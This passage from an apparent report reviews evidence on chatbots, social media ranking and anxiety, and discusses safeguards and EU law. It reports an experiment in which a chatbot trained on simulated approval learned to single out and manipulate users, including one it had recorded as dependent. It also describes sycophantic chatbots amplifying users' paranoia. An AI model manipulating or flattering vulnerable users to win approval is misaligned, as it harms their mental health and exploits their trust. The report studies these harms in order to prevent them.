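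A small rise in everyone's symptoms can also matter. If 10% of teenagers score above the cut-off for an anxiety disorder and everyone's score rises by 0.06 standard deviations, about 11.1% will score above it. Among 10 million teenagers, that is about 110,000 more above the cut-off.

Teenagers seem to respond differently to social media. For *The effect of social media on adolescents' well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (2020), Beyens and colleagues questioned 63 Dutch teenagers six times a day for a week. After scrolling through social media, 46% tended to feel better, 10% felt worse, and the rest felt much the same. The sample was small, and these were passing moods. But if a similar split holds for lasting anxiety, a trial's average could show a benefit while some participants were getting worse.

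Trials are least useful for very rare harm. If a product triggers a psychiatric emergency in one user in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of including at least one case. For harm this rare, an assessor has to rely more on clinical records and case reports, despite their weaknesses.

### Trials of chatbots

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first large chatbot trials, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. Loneliness fell slightly over the month, but so did time with other people. Because the trial had no group without a chatbot, holidays or the season might explain both changes.

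Fang and colleagues' widely reported finding was that heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after adjusting for their levels at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so this part of the study wasn't randomised. A bad month might have led someone to talk to ChatGPT more. The study also didn't measure anxiety.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made versions of a Llama model that ranged from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. They did this by adding or subtracting a pattern of numbers inside the model. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied whether the conversations were about the person's emotional life or British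 politics, and randomly decided whether the model could draw on the person's earlier chats.

Whether the model was warm or cold made no difference to emotional health, a combined score for anxiety, depression and well-being (estimated difference 0.00 standard deviations, plausible range −0.05 to 0.05). Access to earlier chats made no difference either. People who discussed emotional subjects scored slightly worse than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. However, a separate group that talked to the model only once did no better than those who discussed emotional subjects, so the gap may exist because political debate helped a little, not because emotional conversations did harm.

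People at first found the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but that lead shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session, and sadness at the end of conversations grew. Kirk and colleagues report that 23% of participants showed signs of dependency, because they wanted the chatbot more while liking it less.

That figure is less alarming than it sounds. Wanting rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%, so if the two were unrelated, about 28% would show both changes by chance. The comparison between randomised groups is stronger evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed both changes. This pattern is not a diagnosis, but it is a reason for caution about training on first impressions, because people's early ratings overstated how much they would enjoy the warm versions later.

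Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked the main services in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. Some asked relatives for recipes they would otherwise have got from ChatGPT. The group's emotional state did not change significantly.

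Participants in this trial mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the result doesn't depend on people treating it as a friend. Uneven dropout could have affected the result, since about 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this and got similar results, but such an adjustment can't rule out every difference between those who left and those who stayed.

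Smaller trials also show little sign that chatbots harm the average person. For *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano asked 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to the chatbot Replika or playing word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

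*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) describes a trial of 296 new university students. A supportive chatbot reduced negative mood more than keeping a short diary did, but not loneliness. Texting another student reduced loneliness. The researchers stress that the trial doesn't show that chatbots are harmful, but students who used the chatbot may have missed a conversation they could have had with someone else.

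Longer studies have found less favourable results, but it is harder to tell cause from effect in them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Initial use of the app did not directly predict later well-being, but people who were still heavily involved with it at the end had lower well-being and spent less time with other people. Since the final survey measured all three at once, low well-being could have led people to become more involved with the app and see others less.

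Adevărul's *Singurătatea nu se tratează cu AI* summarises a study in which Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. People who used chatbots more later felt somewhat lonelier, and people who felt lonelier later used chatbots more. Both effects were small, but they could still reinforce each other.

### Company figures and patient records

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known figures on how many users may be in serious trouble. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

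| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These groups overlap, and the shares depend heavily on how accurate the detection system is. Suppose that 500 of a million users actually show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that finds 400 of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, or about 300 people, will flag about 700 people in total, or 0.07% of users. More than two fifths of the people flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says its estimates may change materially.

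The figures also don't establish that ChatGPT made anyone ill. A product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are psychotic or suicidal for other reasons, and OpenAI published no comparison with similar people who don't use it. There is no figure for anxiety, or for users who ask about the same fear every night.

In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, Danish researchers looked for mentions of chatbots in the records of a large psychiatric service. The service had about 54,000 patients, according to The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?*. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that the search included misspellings such as "ChatGBT" and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes and judged that 38 patients had experienced potentially harmful consequences. The most common was worsening delusions,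 in 11 patients.

Thirty-eight out of 54,000 is about 7 in 10,000, but that isn't the rate of harm, because staff may not have asked about chatbots and patients may not have mentioned them. On the other hand, a note that a patient's delusions grew while she was talking to ChatGPT doesn't establish that the conversations were the cause. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the work, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe conditions such as schizophrenia. Treating them as risky seems a sensible precaution for clinicians, even without proof of cause.

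Case reports can help show whether heavy chatbot use began before or after a person's symptoms. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man with a history of social anxiety who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He started spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only after he had begun treatment. The heavy use therefore can't have started his delusions, though it may have made them harder to treat.

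*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes another case, in which the clinicians regarded the chatbot as one of several factors and not the primary cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the evidence so far can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Such cases are still a good reason for psychiatrists to ask patients about their chatbot use.

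People's own accounts mention anxiety more often. Cohen's *How AI chatbots keep you coming back for more* describes a study of 334 Reddit posts by people who thought they were, or might become, addicted to chatbots. Some became anxious when they tried to stop, and one described chest pain when not chatting. One group was caught in an endless loop of questions and answers. Like the posts from the OCD forum, these can't show how common the problem is, but a study that measures anxiety only while people are using a chatbot could miss the anxiety they feel when they stop.

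### "Technological folie à deux"

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose in *Technological folie à deux* that a person and a chatbot can do something similar, which they call bidirectional belief amplification.

Suppose a man suspects that his colleagues are plotting against him. He tells a sycophantic chatbot, which treats the suspicion as reasonable. He takes the reply as confirmation from a well-informed outsider. He sounds more certain in his next message, and the chatbot bases its next reply partly on that message. Friends might interrupt this process by doubting him, but he may be seeing less of them.

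Dohnány and colleagues expect the risk to be higher for people with psychosis, who may become certain on very little evidence. They also mention social anxiety. A chatbot can't reject anyone, so a person who fears rejection may prefer it to people and miss the chance to learn that they are friendlier than she expected. Reassurance can prolong a fear in a similar way, by helping someone avoid uncertainty rather than people.

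To test the idea, the researchers had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a worker whose team hadn't invited him to lunch, and another play the chatbot. They varied the worker's level of paranoia and gave the chatbot one of six conversational styles, from encouraging paranoia to asking questions. A third copy rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Across 300 ten-turn conversations, a more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply, with coefficients of 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user.

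Influence in both directions doesn't always lead to escalation. In a simplified version, each side's next rating depends partly on its own last rating and partly on the other's:

next rating = carry-over × own last rating + 0.4 × other's last rating

If both scores start at 5 and the carry-over is 0.5, both fall to 4.5 and the paranoia fades. If the carry-over is 0.7, both rise to 5.5 and the paranoia keeps growing until it reaches the top of the scale. The same chatbot can therefore intensify a stubborn belief while a passing worry fades.

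The simulation shows that a language model's replies can shift with a paranoid user's messages. It can't show that a person would become more paranoid, because the "user" was also a language model, built to continue text consistently. Some of the chatbots had instructions to encourage paranoia, so the results also don't show how often an ordinary chatbot would do so. Dohnány and colleagues call many parts of their proposal speculative and say that nobody knows how common the process is.

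### Chatbots built for therapy

The largest measured effects of chatbots on anxiety are beneficial. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot trained for mental health treatment, in a randomised trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) summarises the results. Among people with generalised anxiety, symptom scores fell by 2.3 points after four weeks of access, compared with 0.1 points for those on a waiting list. The difference was about 0.8 standard deviations, more than ten times the effect of leaving Facebook.

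The two figures aren't quite comparable. The Therabot participants already had symptoms, so they had more room to improve, and people on a waiting list know they aren't being treated. The research team also watched the conversations and could step in. The trial shows that a chatbot can help anxious people under those conditions, but it doesn't show that an ordinary assistant would.

Other evidence of benefit is weaker. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults who used a chatbot from Slingshot AI, a company where some of the researchers work. Average anxiety fell by about 0.8 standard deviations within ten weeks, though 57% of participants didn't respond to the treatment. The study also had no comparison group, and people often seek help when they feel worst and then improve anyway.

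Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, ran a randomised trial of the Flourish app and found that the main benefit was better mood. Two of the researchers work for the app's developer, and a third, Julian De Freitas, advises the company and holds shares in it. He also co-wrote the audit of how apps respond to goodbyes, in which Flourish did best, so it would be useful to have both studies repeated independently.

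### Whether engagement or fear is the cause

Trials in which people quit social media support the claim that it makes some people feel worse, and clinical cases suggest that chatbots can contribute to severe illness in a few. But people who quit Facebook give up their friends' photos, notifications and advertisements along with the algorithm that ranks their feed, so an improvement in their mood doesn't show which of these was responsible.

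Students' mental health worsened as Facebook spread through American colleges, years before the site had a "like" button or its later ranking formula. This is evidence that engagement ranking isn't the whole explanation. Braghieri and colleagues suspect that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with their friends. Ranking may add to such a problem. In the Twitter audit, posts chosen for engagement made readers slightly more anxious than recent posts did, but the audit measured readers' reactions to single posts rather than their mental health.

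The most direct way to test the claim that optimising for engagement harms mental health is to change a product's ranking and keep everything else the same. Meta and outside researchers did this in 2020, when they gave tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a feed in date order for three months. These users spent much less time on the apps, but the main published results, by Guess and colleagues (2023), concern political attitudes, not anxiety. The claim is plausible and has some indirect support, but the trials haven't established it.

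There is even less evidence that adapting to a person's fears causes lasting harm. The Alberta spider program could raise people's stress within minutes, but nobody checked whether they were more afraid of spiders a month later. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the chatbot's memory of earlier chats had no effect on emotional health. But the researchers didn't train the model on each person's reactions, so training didn't reward it for finding and using a fear.

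*MEM-STRESS* (2026) tested a stress-management chatbot that received data from users' wearable devices, a setup closer to the pulse-reading games. People whose chatbot remembered these data wrote more about their bodies than the comparison group, by 0.56 standard deviations, but the groups did not differ significantly in their use of distress words. Writing more about the body may be harmless for most people, but someone with health anxiety might react differently to a chatbot that keeps drawing their attention to their pulse. A trial could test this by recruiting people with health anxiety and measuring their fear of illness over several months.

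## Choosing safeguards and checking that they work

A designer who wants to stop a product from using people's fears can change its reward, the information it has about each person, how it is trained and what it shows. The reward is the best place to start, because a better reward can protect vulnerable people without anyone having to identify them.

### Changing the signal

The simplest change is to stop rewarding reactions that fear can increase. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts. The paper came out of a workshop with people from seven large platforms, where participants from two other platforms said they also rank political and health posts differently.

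A company could instead drop the predictions and show posts roughly in date order. In Meta's 2020 trial of such feeds, people spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram, but the share of untrustworthy material rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Engagement-based ranking also includes quality filters, so removing it entirely could expose a frightened reader to more false alarms.

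A safeguard may reduce engagement only temporarily. YouTube once lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, and after three weeks viewing time was down by 0.5%. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before launching it, so they can easily reject a safeguard before engagement has had time to recover.

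Another option is to ask people whether an item was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. Few people answer, so companies train a model to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of only 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. People also give almost everything a 4 or 5 out of 5, so the wording of the options matters. YouTube has tried a scale with one bad option and four good ones, ending in "absolutely outstanding".

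Surveys can still change what people see. In a 15-day test, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether it predicted users would call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The timing of the survey probably matters more for fear than for politics. The woman who asks about her mole would say a soothing reply was worth her time if asked right away, so a designer should ask her the next day. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness, but it didn't describe those measures.

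Milli and colleagues also tried a variant of the calmer, stated-preference list from their Twitter audit. When a person wanted several posts equally, it ranked those without hostility to the other side first. This greatly reduced this hostility without showing people more posts from their own side. A designer could also break ties in favour of less frightening posts, which would never override what the person asked for.

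People can also steer a feed with written preferences. *Compass* (2026) tested such a feed, and its users rated their time as better spent than users of an ordinary feed did, but the difference could be due to chance. The tool made no significant difference to how well the feed matched people's wishes about what to avoid, which is discouraging for a nervous flyer who wants to write "no turbulence". Participants also tended to write preferences in reaction to what appeared, so she might have to see a frightening clip before she writes that preference. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-ranked people's own Twitter feeds by basic human values and produced a noticeably different experience, though it may not have been a calmer one.

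The largest test of alternative rankings so far found no effect on well-being. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American volunteers for six months. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal ranking or one of five alternatives, such as moving compassionate posts up or adding reliable news. Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between political camps by about 0.03 standard deviations. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, but about 20 seconds a day more on X. They also reported somewhat worse experiences.

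None of the five rankings targeted frightening posts, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit for anxious people. But its results fit a wider pattern. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures like well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Facebook's 2012 experiment, which removed some emotional posts from feeds, also had tiny effects. Narrower goals are easier to reach. One platform said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but could hardly change teenagers' general well-being. An assessor should therefore check whether anxious users see fewer frightening posts and feel less afraid the next day, and should judge the new signal a failure if survey scores rise but neither of these improves.

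A product that measures fear directly can keep it at a set level instead of maximizing it. Someone qualified needs to choose that level, and the product needs to log the material it uses as well as the fear readings. If the readings stay flat while the material gets steadily worse, the set level isn't protecting anyone.

### Limiting what the system knows

A company can also keep inferred fears and mental-health traits out of its ranking and advertising systems. Deleting a field labelled "anxious" is easy but may achieve little, because a system can infer the same trait from other data. When researchers trained a chatbot on simulated thumbs-ups, it learned to use favourite colour to identify users whose approval it could win through manipulation. A viewing history full of emergency landings is a much better clue to a user's fears.

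To check whether the deletion worked, a company could recruit users who agree to fill in an anxiety questionnaire. An analyst would then try to predict their scores from the data the ranking system still receives. If the predictions are as good as they were before, that data still contains the information in the deleted label. Shortening the viewing history would remove more of this information, but it would also make personalisation worse. For example, a nervous flyer who marked turbulence videos as unwanted last month would have to do it again.

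Limiting a chatbot's memory involves a similar trade-off. With less history, the chatbot has fewer clues about who is easy to please. But if it forgets that someone asked about the same mole yesterday, it can't notice the repetition.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a compromise called safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI says they are not for general personalisation.

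In tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a reader can't tell how often the model still fails. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for accuracy. A false note could make the chatbot treat someone as dangerous or suicidal in a later conversation.

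The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Extending them to everyday fears would help a chatbot recognise when someone repeatedly seeks reassurance, but OpenAI would then keep notes on the worries of far more people.

### Training without a reason to change people

In the experiment with simulated thumbs-ups, neither adding safety examples nor filtering feedback eliminated harmful behaviour. Some researchers have instead changed the objective so that the system is not rewarded for changing its users.

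*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) illustrates its method with a program whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, next to a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1 | Reward 1 |
| Take the short way | Blocked | Reward 10 |
| Push the person | Person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

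An ordinary program learns to push the person and take the short way, for a reward of 10. A path-specific objective calculates the reward as if the person stayed on the path, whatever the program did. Pushing the person and taking the short way now counts as 0, so the program takes the long way for 1. If the person falls in by accident, the program will use the short way, but it has no incentive to cause the fall.

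In the nervous flyer's case, the path runs through her fear. The training would count tomorrow's viewing time as if today's clips had left her fear unchanged, so the app would have no reason to make her more afraid. It would still have a reason to show her turbulence, because she watches it for 7 minutes at her current level of fear.

The method also depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, the assumption that a system that isn't trying to change something is unlikely to damage it by accident. Fear may not be stable in this sense, since alarming clips can frighten a viewer even if the app chose them only to fill the next few minutes.

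In tests on a simulated news recommender, all three versions of the method slowed the drift in users' interests, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. But the interests still drifted, even when the recommender chose at random, because the simulation assumed that people come to like whatever they see. Designers also need an estimate of how users would have changed anyway. Experiments alone can't provide this estimate beyond a single step, so designers must rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

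The other approach penalizes a system for changing people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model of users on past recommendations and choices, then use it to predict how a new recommender would change those users.

Suppose a viewer liked cookery videos in January but, after months with an app, prefers disaster footage. An ordinary recommender gets full credit for showing her disasters. The new objective adds two more scores, one for how well the footage would have suited her in January and one for how well it would suit her if the app had been choosing at random since then. Disaster footage does badly on both. The researchers' simulated users produced these averages:

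| How well the recommendations suit | Ordinary objective | With the extra scores |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| Their preferences at the start | −0.1 | 6.2 |
| Their preferences after random recommendations | −1.1 | 4.6 |
| Total | 6.3 | 16.1 |

Engagement in the first row fell by almost 30%, which a company might not accept, although the paper describes the loss as slight. The loss was about 14% when the recommender trained on the learned model of users instead of the simulated users.

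This method assumes that designers know how preferences lead to choices. The predictions held up in tests where that assumption was slightly wrong, but fear could cause a larger error, because a nervous flyer may watch crash videos out of dread rather than preference.

The method also assumes that a person's initial state is fairly safe. If she already has a phobia, the method would penalize an app for helping her overcome it. In the 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues accept that many changes in people are good and that the initial state is a poor baseline. This report cites no published test of either method on real people's fears, and both methods deal with recommenders rather than chatbots. A company that tried one could give some consenting users randomly chosen recommendations. If fear grew faster among the other users, the method would have failed.

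### Changing what a chatbot says

Developers have mostly tried to improve their models' replies. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 clinicians. The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations and trained the model on them. It estimates that replies that fell short of the guides became 65% to 80% less common in real use.

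| Subject | Acceptable replies in automated tests, before and after | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27%, then 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77%, then 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50%, then 97% | 42% |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* also gives automated scores for mental health and emotional reliance. These tests measure the update against GPT-5 from August, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. A test based on the same guides as the training will also probably overstate how well the model does. The clinicians provide better evidence, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. All these figures measure replies, not whether users became healthier.

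Other changes affect which model responds and how reliable it stays as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that conversations showing acute distress would go to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying and follows safety rules more consistently. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* listed safeguards in long conversations among the areas needing work. By October, the company estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

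Anthropic announced in December 2025 that Claude would show a banner with helplines when a detector found signs of suicide or self-harm. It also reported that Claude Opus 4.5 replied appropriately in 86% of difficult multi-turn conversations, up from 56% for Opus 4.1.

None of these measures deals directly with repeated reassurance. One of OpenAI's sample replies addresses a user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. It tells him firmly that this is impossible, offers calming exercises, suggests seeing a doctor and invites him to keep talking. That may be right for a frightened person in a crisis, but if someone with OCD asks the same question every night, a firm denial and an invitation to continue could reinforce the compulsion to ask.

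Under a better rule for repeated questions, the chatbot would first check whether anything is new. If the mole has changed, the chatbot should answer fully and recommend a doctor. If nothing has changed, it could help the user leave the question alone for the night, as the less soothing chatbot does in the ten-evening example. Doing this at the first clear repetition makes sense because replacing a single bad reply in SIM-VAIL slightly improved the replies that followed.

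This rule would annoy some users and occasionally delay someone with a real problem. It could also appear to work when it hadn't. If the person rephrases her question, opens a new conversation or goes to a competitor, the company may record fewer repeated questions even though she is just as afraid. The company would have to ask her whether her fear had eased.

### Breaks, trusted people and age limits

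Since August 2025, ChatGPT has shown a pop-up during long sessions that suggests a break and includes a button to keep chatting. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on whether people stop. The reminder would also not appear for someone who visits every night but only briefly.

Reminders to rest can increase use. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large video platform that, between 1 and 5 a.m., promoted short videos of celebrities telling viewers to rest. Among randomly chosen users who could receive the videos, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

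Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender learned from the reminders that some users liked celebrity videos more than it had estimated, so it showed them more of these videos. ChatGPT's reminder may not have the same effect, because a plain pop-up wouldn't reveal a taste for celebrities. But a company should keep people's reactions to reminders out of its training data. It should also compare their use with that of a group that gets no reminders, and continue the comparison for at least several weeks after the reminders stop.

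A chatbot can also bring in another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user name a friend, relative or carer, who must accept. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. Any message to the contact is short and gives the general reason but no transcript.

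Human review and advance consent make this less intrusive than an automatic alert, but some users may still hide suicidal thoughts because they don't want a relative to know. A fall in alerts could therefore mean the feature is failing. OpenAI's announcement doesn't report any effect on users. For reassurance seeking, a similar referral could do harm by moving the nightly question from the chatbot to a husband, so the contact would need advice on how to respond.

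Age limits don't require companies to judge anyone's mental health, but companies still have to work out who is a child. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the company's model uses signals such as account age, usage patterns and the hours when someone is active. ChatGPT shows likely teenagers less content involving violence, sex, self-harm or extreme dieting. When the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies these protections, and adults can remove them by proving their age with a selfie.

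ChatGPT's age prediction mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. It classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by The Decoder. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would be 12 million children. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in teen mode and objected to handing over more personal data to get out. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that an account may also move to the teen version after years as an adult one. Lowering the threshold for classing users as minors would protect more children but force more adults to prove their age.

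Other companies have restricted the product itself. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, starting with a two-hour daily limit. Meta announced controls that would let parents turn off teenagers' private chats with its AI characters, and in January 2026 it paused teenagers' access to those characters. A ban is simple to explain, but it also removes the conversations that help. It fails if teenagers lie about their age or move to an app with fewer safeguards.

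### When to halt a release

A new version can improve the average and still make one group worse. Suppose 5% of users are highly anxious and their fear rises by 0.2 standard deviations, while everyone else's falls by 0.03. The average change is

0.05 × 0.2 − 0.95 × 0.03 = −0.0185 standard deviations

This looks like a slight improvement. A company should therefore name the groups it wants to protect before the test, and refuse to release a version that leaves any of them worse off by more than a set amount.

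The company should have to show that serious harm is unlikely. Requiring only "no significant harm" isn't enough, because a test with 30 anxious people will rarely find a statistically significant effect. To rule out a worsening of 0.1 standard deviations, the company would need about 1,600 anxious people using each version, which gives a harmless version an 80% chance of passing. If 5% of users are anxious, a random sample would need 32,000 people per version, so recruiting anxious volunteers is much cheaper.

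A company that checks 20 groups separately at the usual 5% level has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. It should choose a few groups for good clinical reasons and adjust the threshold for the number of tests. The rule also stops working if managers keep running new tests until a version passes.

In a related approach, YouTube researchers focused on the 5% of people who saw the most "unhealthy" videos, rather than on reducing those videos for the average viewer. This requires knowing what people watched but not diagnosing anyone. OpenAI's standard pre-release tests now include emotional reliance and mental health emergencies, but detecting a slower harm, such as the reassurance cycle, would require a comparison with users who stay on the old version for months.

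### Protecting people without profiling them

During a test, volunteers can tell a company that they are anxious. Once the product is public, the company has to work out which users are anxious before it can adapt the product to protect them, and it could use the same information to exploit them. In the experiment with simulated thumbs-ups, notes describing a user as dependent enabled the model to target him. A chatbot trained with a different reward could have used the same notes to treat him with more care.

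One position is that companies shouldn't look for vulnerable users and should protect everyone equally. This works well for safeguards that have little downside for users who don't need them, such as removing a reward for return visits. It works less well for changes to the system's replies, because many people need only a single reassuring answer.

Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *From Lived Experience to Insight*, give another reason to doubt uniform rules. They surveyed 283 people with experience of mental health problems who had been upset by a chatbot. Their classification lists 19 kinds of chatbot behaviour and 21 kinds of psychological harm. It also lists 15 kinds of personal context, because the same behaviour can affect people differently.

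Others would let companies detect vulnerability but keep that information out of ranking, advertising and ordinary memory. OpenAI's safety summaries follow this plan. Critics can reply that a company able to read the summaries for safety could later change its policy, and users couldn't see that it had. An outside auditor could test the separation by giving two accounts identical histories, adding a safety summary to only one, and comparing the advertisements and recommendations each receives. Companies should also keep ratings from conversations with a safety summary out of training, or the model could learn which comforting replies vulnerable people rate highly.

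Detection also produces false alarms. Showing someone a helpline message by mistake does little harm, but a mistaken label kept across their conversations could do a lot. Safeguards that restrict people more should therefore need stronger evidence to justify their use.

Letting people identify themselves avoids secret profiles. Someone could turn on a setting that limits repeated reassurance, as people now choose a trusted contact. But few would find it. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms only a few percent of people use ranking controls. When Meta's apps made hiding "like" counts optional, 0.72% of people hid them, and when the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden. Also, many people with an anxiety disorder don't know they have one.

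A company can often respond to a pattern without diagnosing the person. For example, its system can count how often someone asks versions of the same question and respond at the fourth, without recording "OCD", and the company can delete the count after a week. The count still reveals something private, but much less than a permanent psychological profile would. This seems the best starting point for reassurance seeking, with longer records kept only for people who ask for them or face grave danger.

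People may object that protecting users in this way is paternalistic. An adult may reasonably want a direct answer when she asks about her mole for the tenth time, and resent software that withholds it for her own good. Farquhar and colleagues mention a related worry, that it may be unethical to write down which beliefs or preferences a system should steer people towards. The same objection applies to setting a target for how afraid someone should be.

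Defenders of safeguards can answer that the product is already steering her if its designers reward return visits, and that declining to add a safeguard leaves that influence in place. But this argument supports removing the reward for return visits more strongly than it supports managing her fears. Carroll and colleagues note in the manipulation paper that some people regard well-meant nudges as beneficial manipulation, while others think they still harm people by bypassing their own reasoning. A chatbot that secretly became less reassuring because it had classed someone as anxious would be open to that criticism, even if the person got better.

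The chatbot could tell her instead, and offer her a choice while she is calm. A man with OCD might ask it to answer his question about the stove only once a night. If he then begged for a second answer, the chatbot would refuse because he had asked it to. He should still be able to cancel the limit, perhaps with a day's delay, and it should never apply if he says he can smell smoke.

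## What the law forbids and requires

A company can skip most of these safeguards unless a law requires them. The laws that come closest to covering the use of people's fears rarely mention fear. Whether a product breaks one of these laws depends on who the user is, what the product led her to do, how much harm followed and where she lives.

Take a 34-year-old woman in Dublin who is afraid of illness. Her video app ranks clips by expected viewing time. She stays longer on videos about missed tumours and early signs of stroke, so the app shows her more of them, until they fill a third of her feed. Nobody at the company chose to frighten her. After four months she sleeps badly and has paid for two private scans that her doctor advised against.

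### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes, and a company that breaks one risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), applies only if all of the following are true:

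1. The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
3. She therefore takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to her or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

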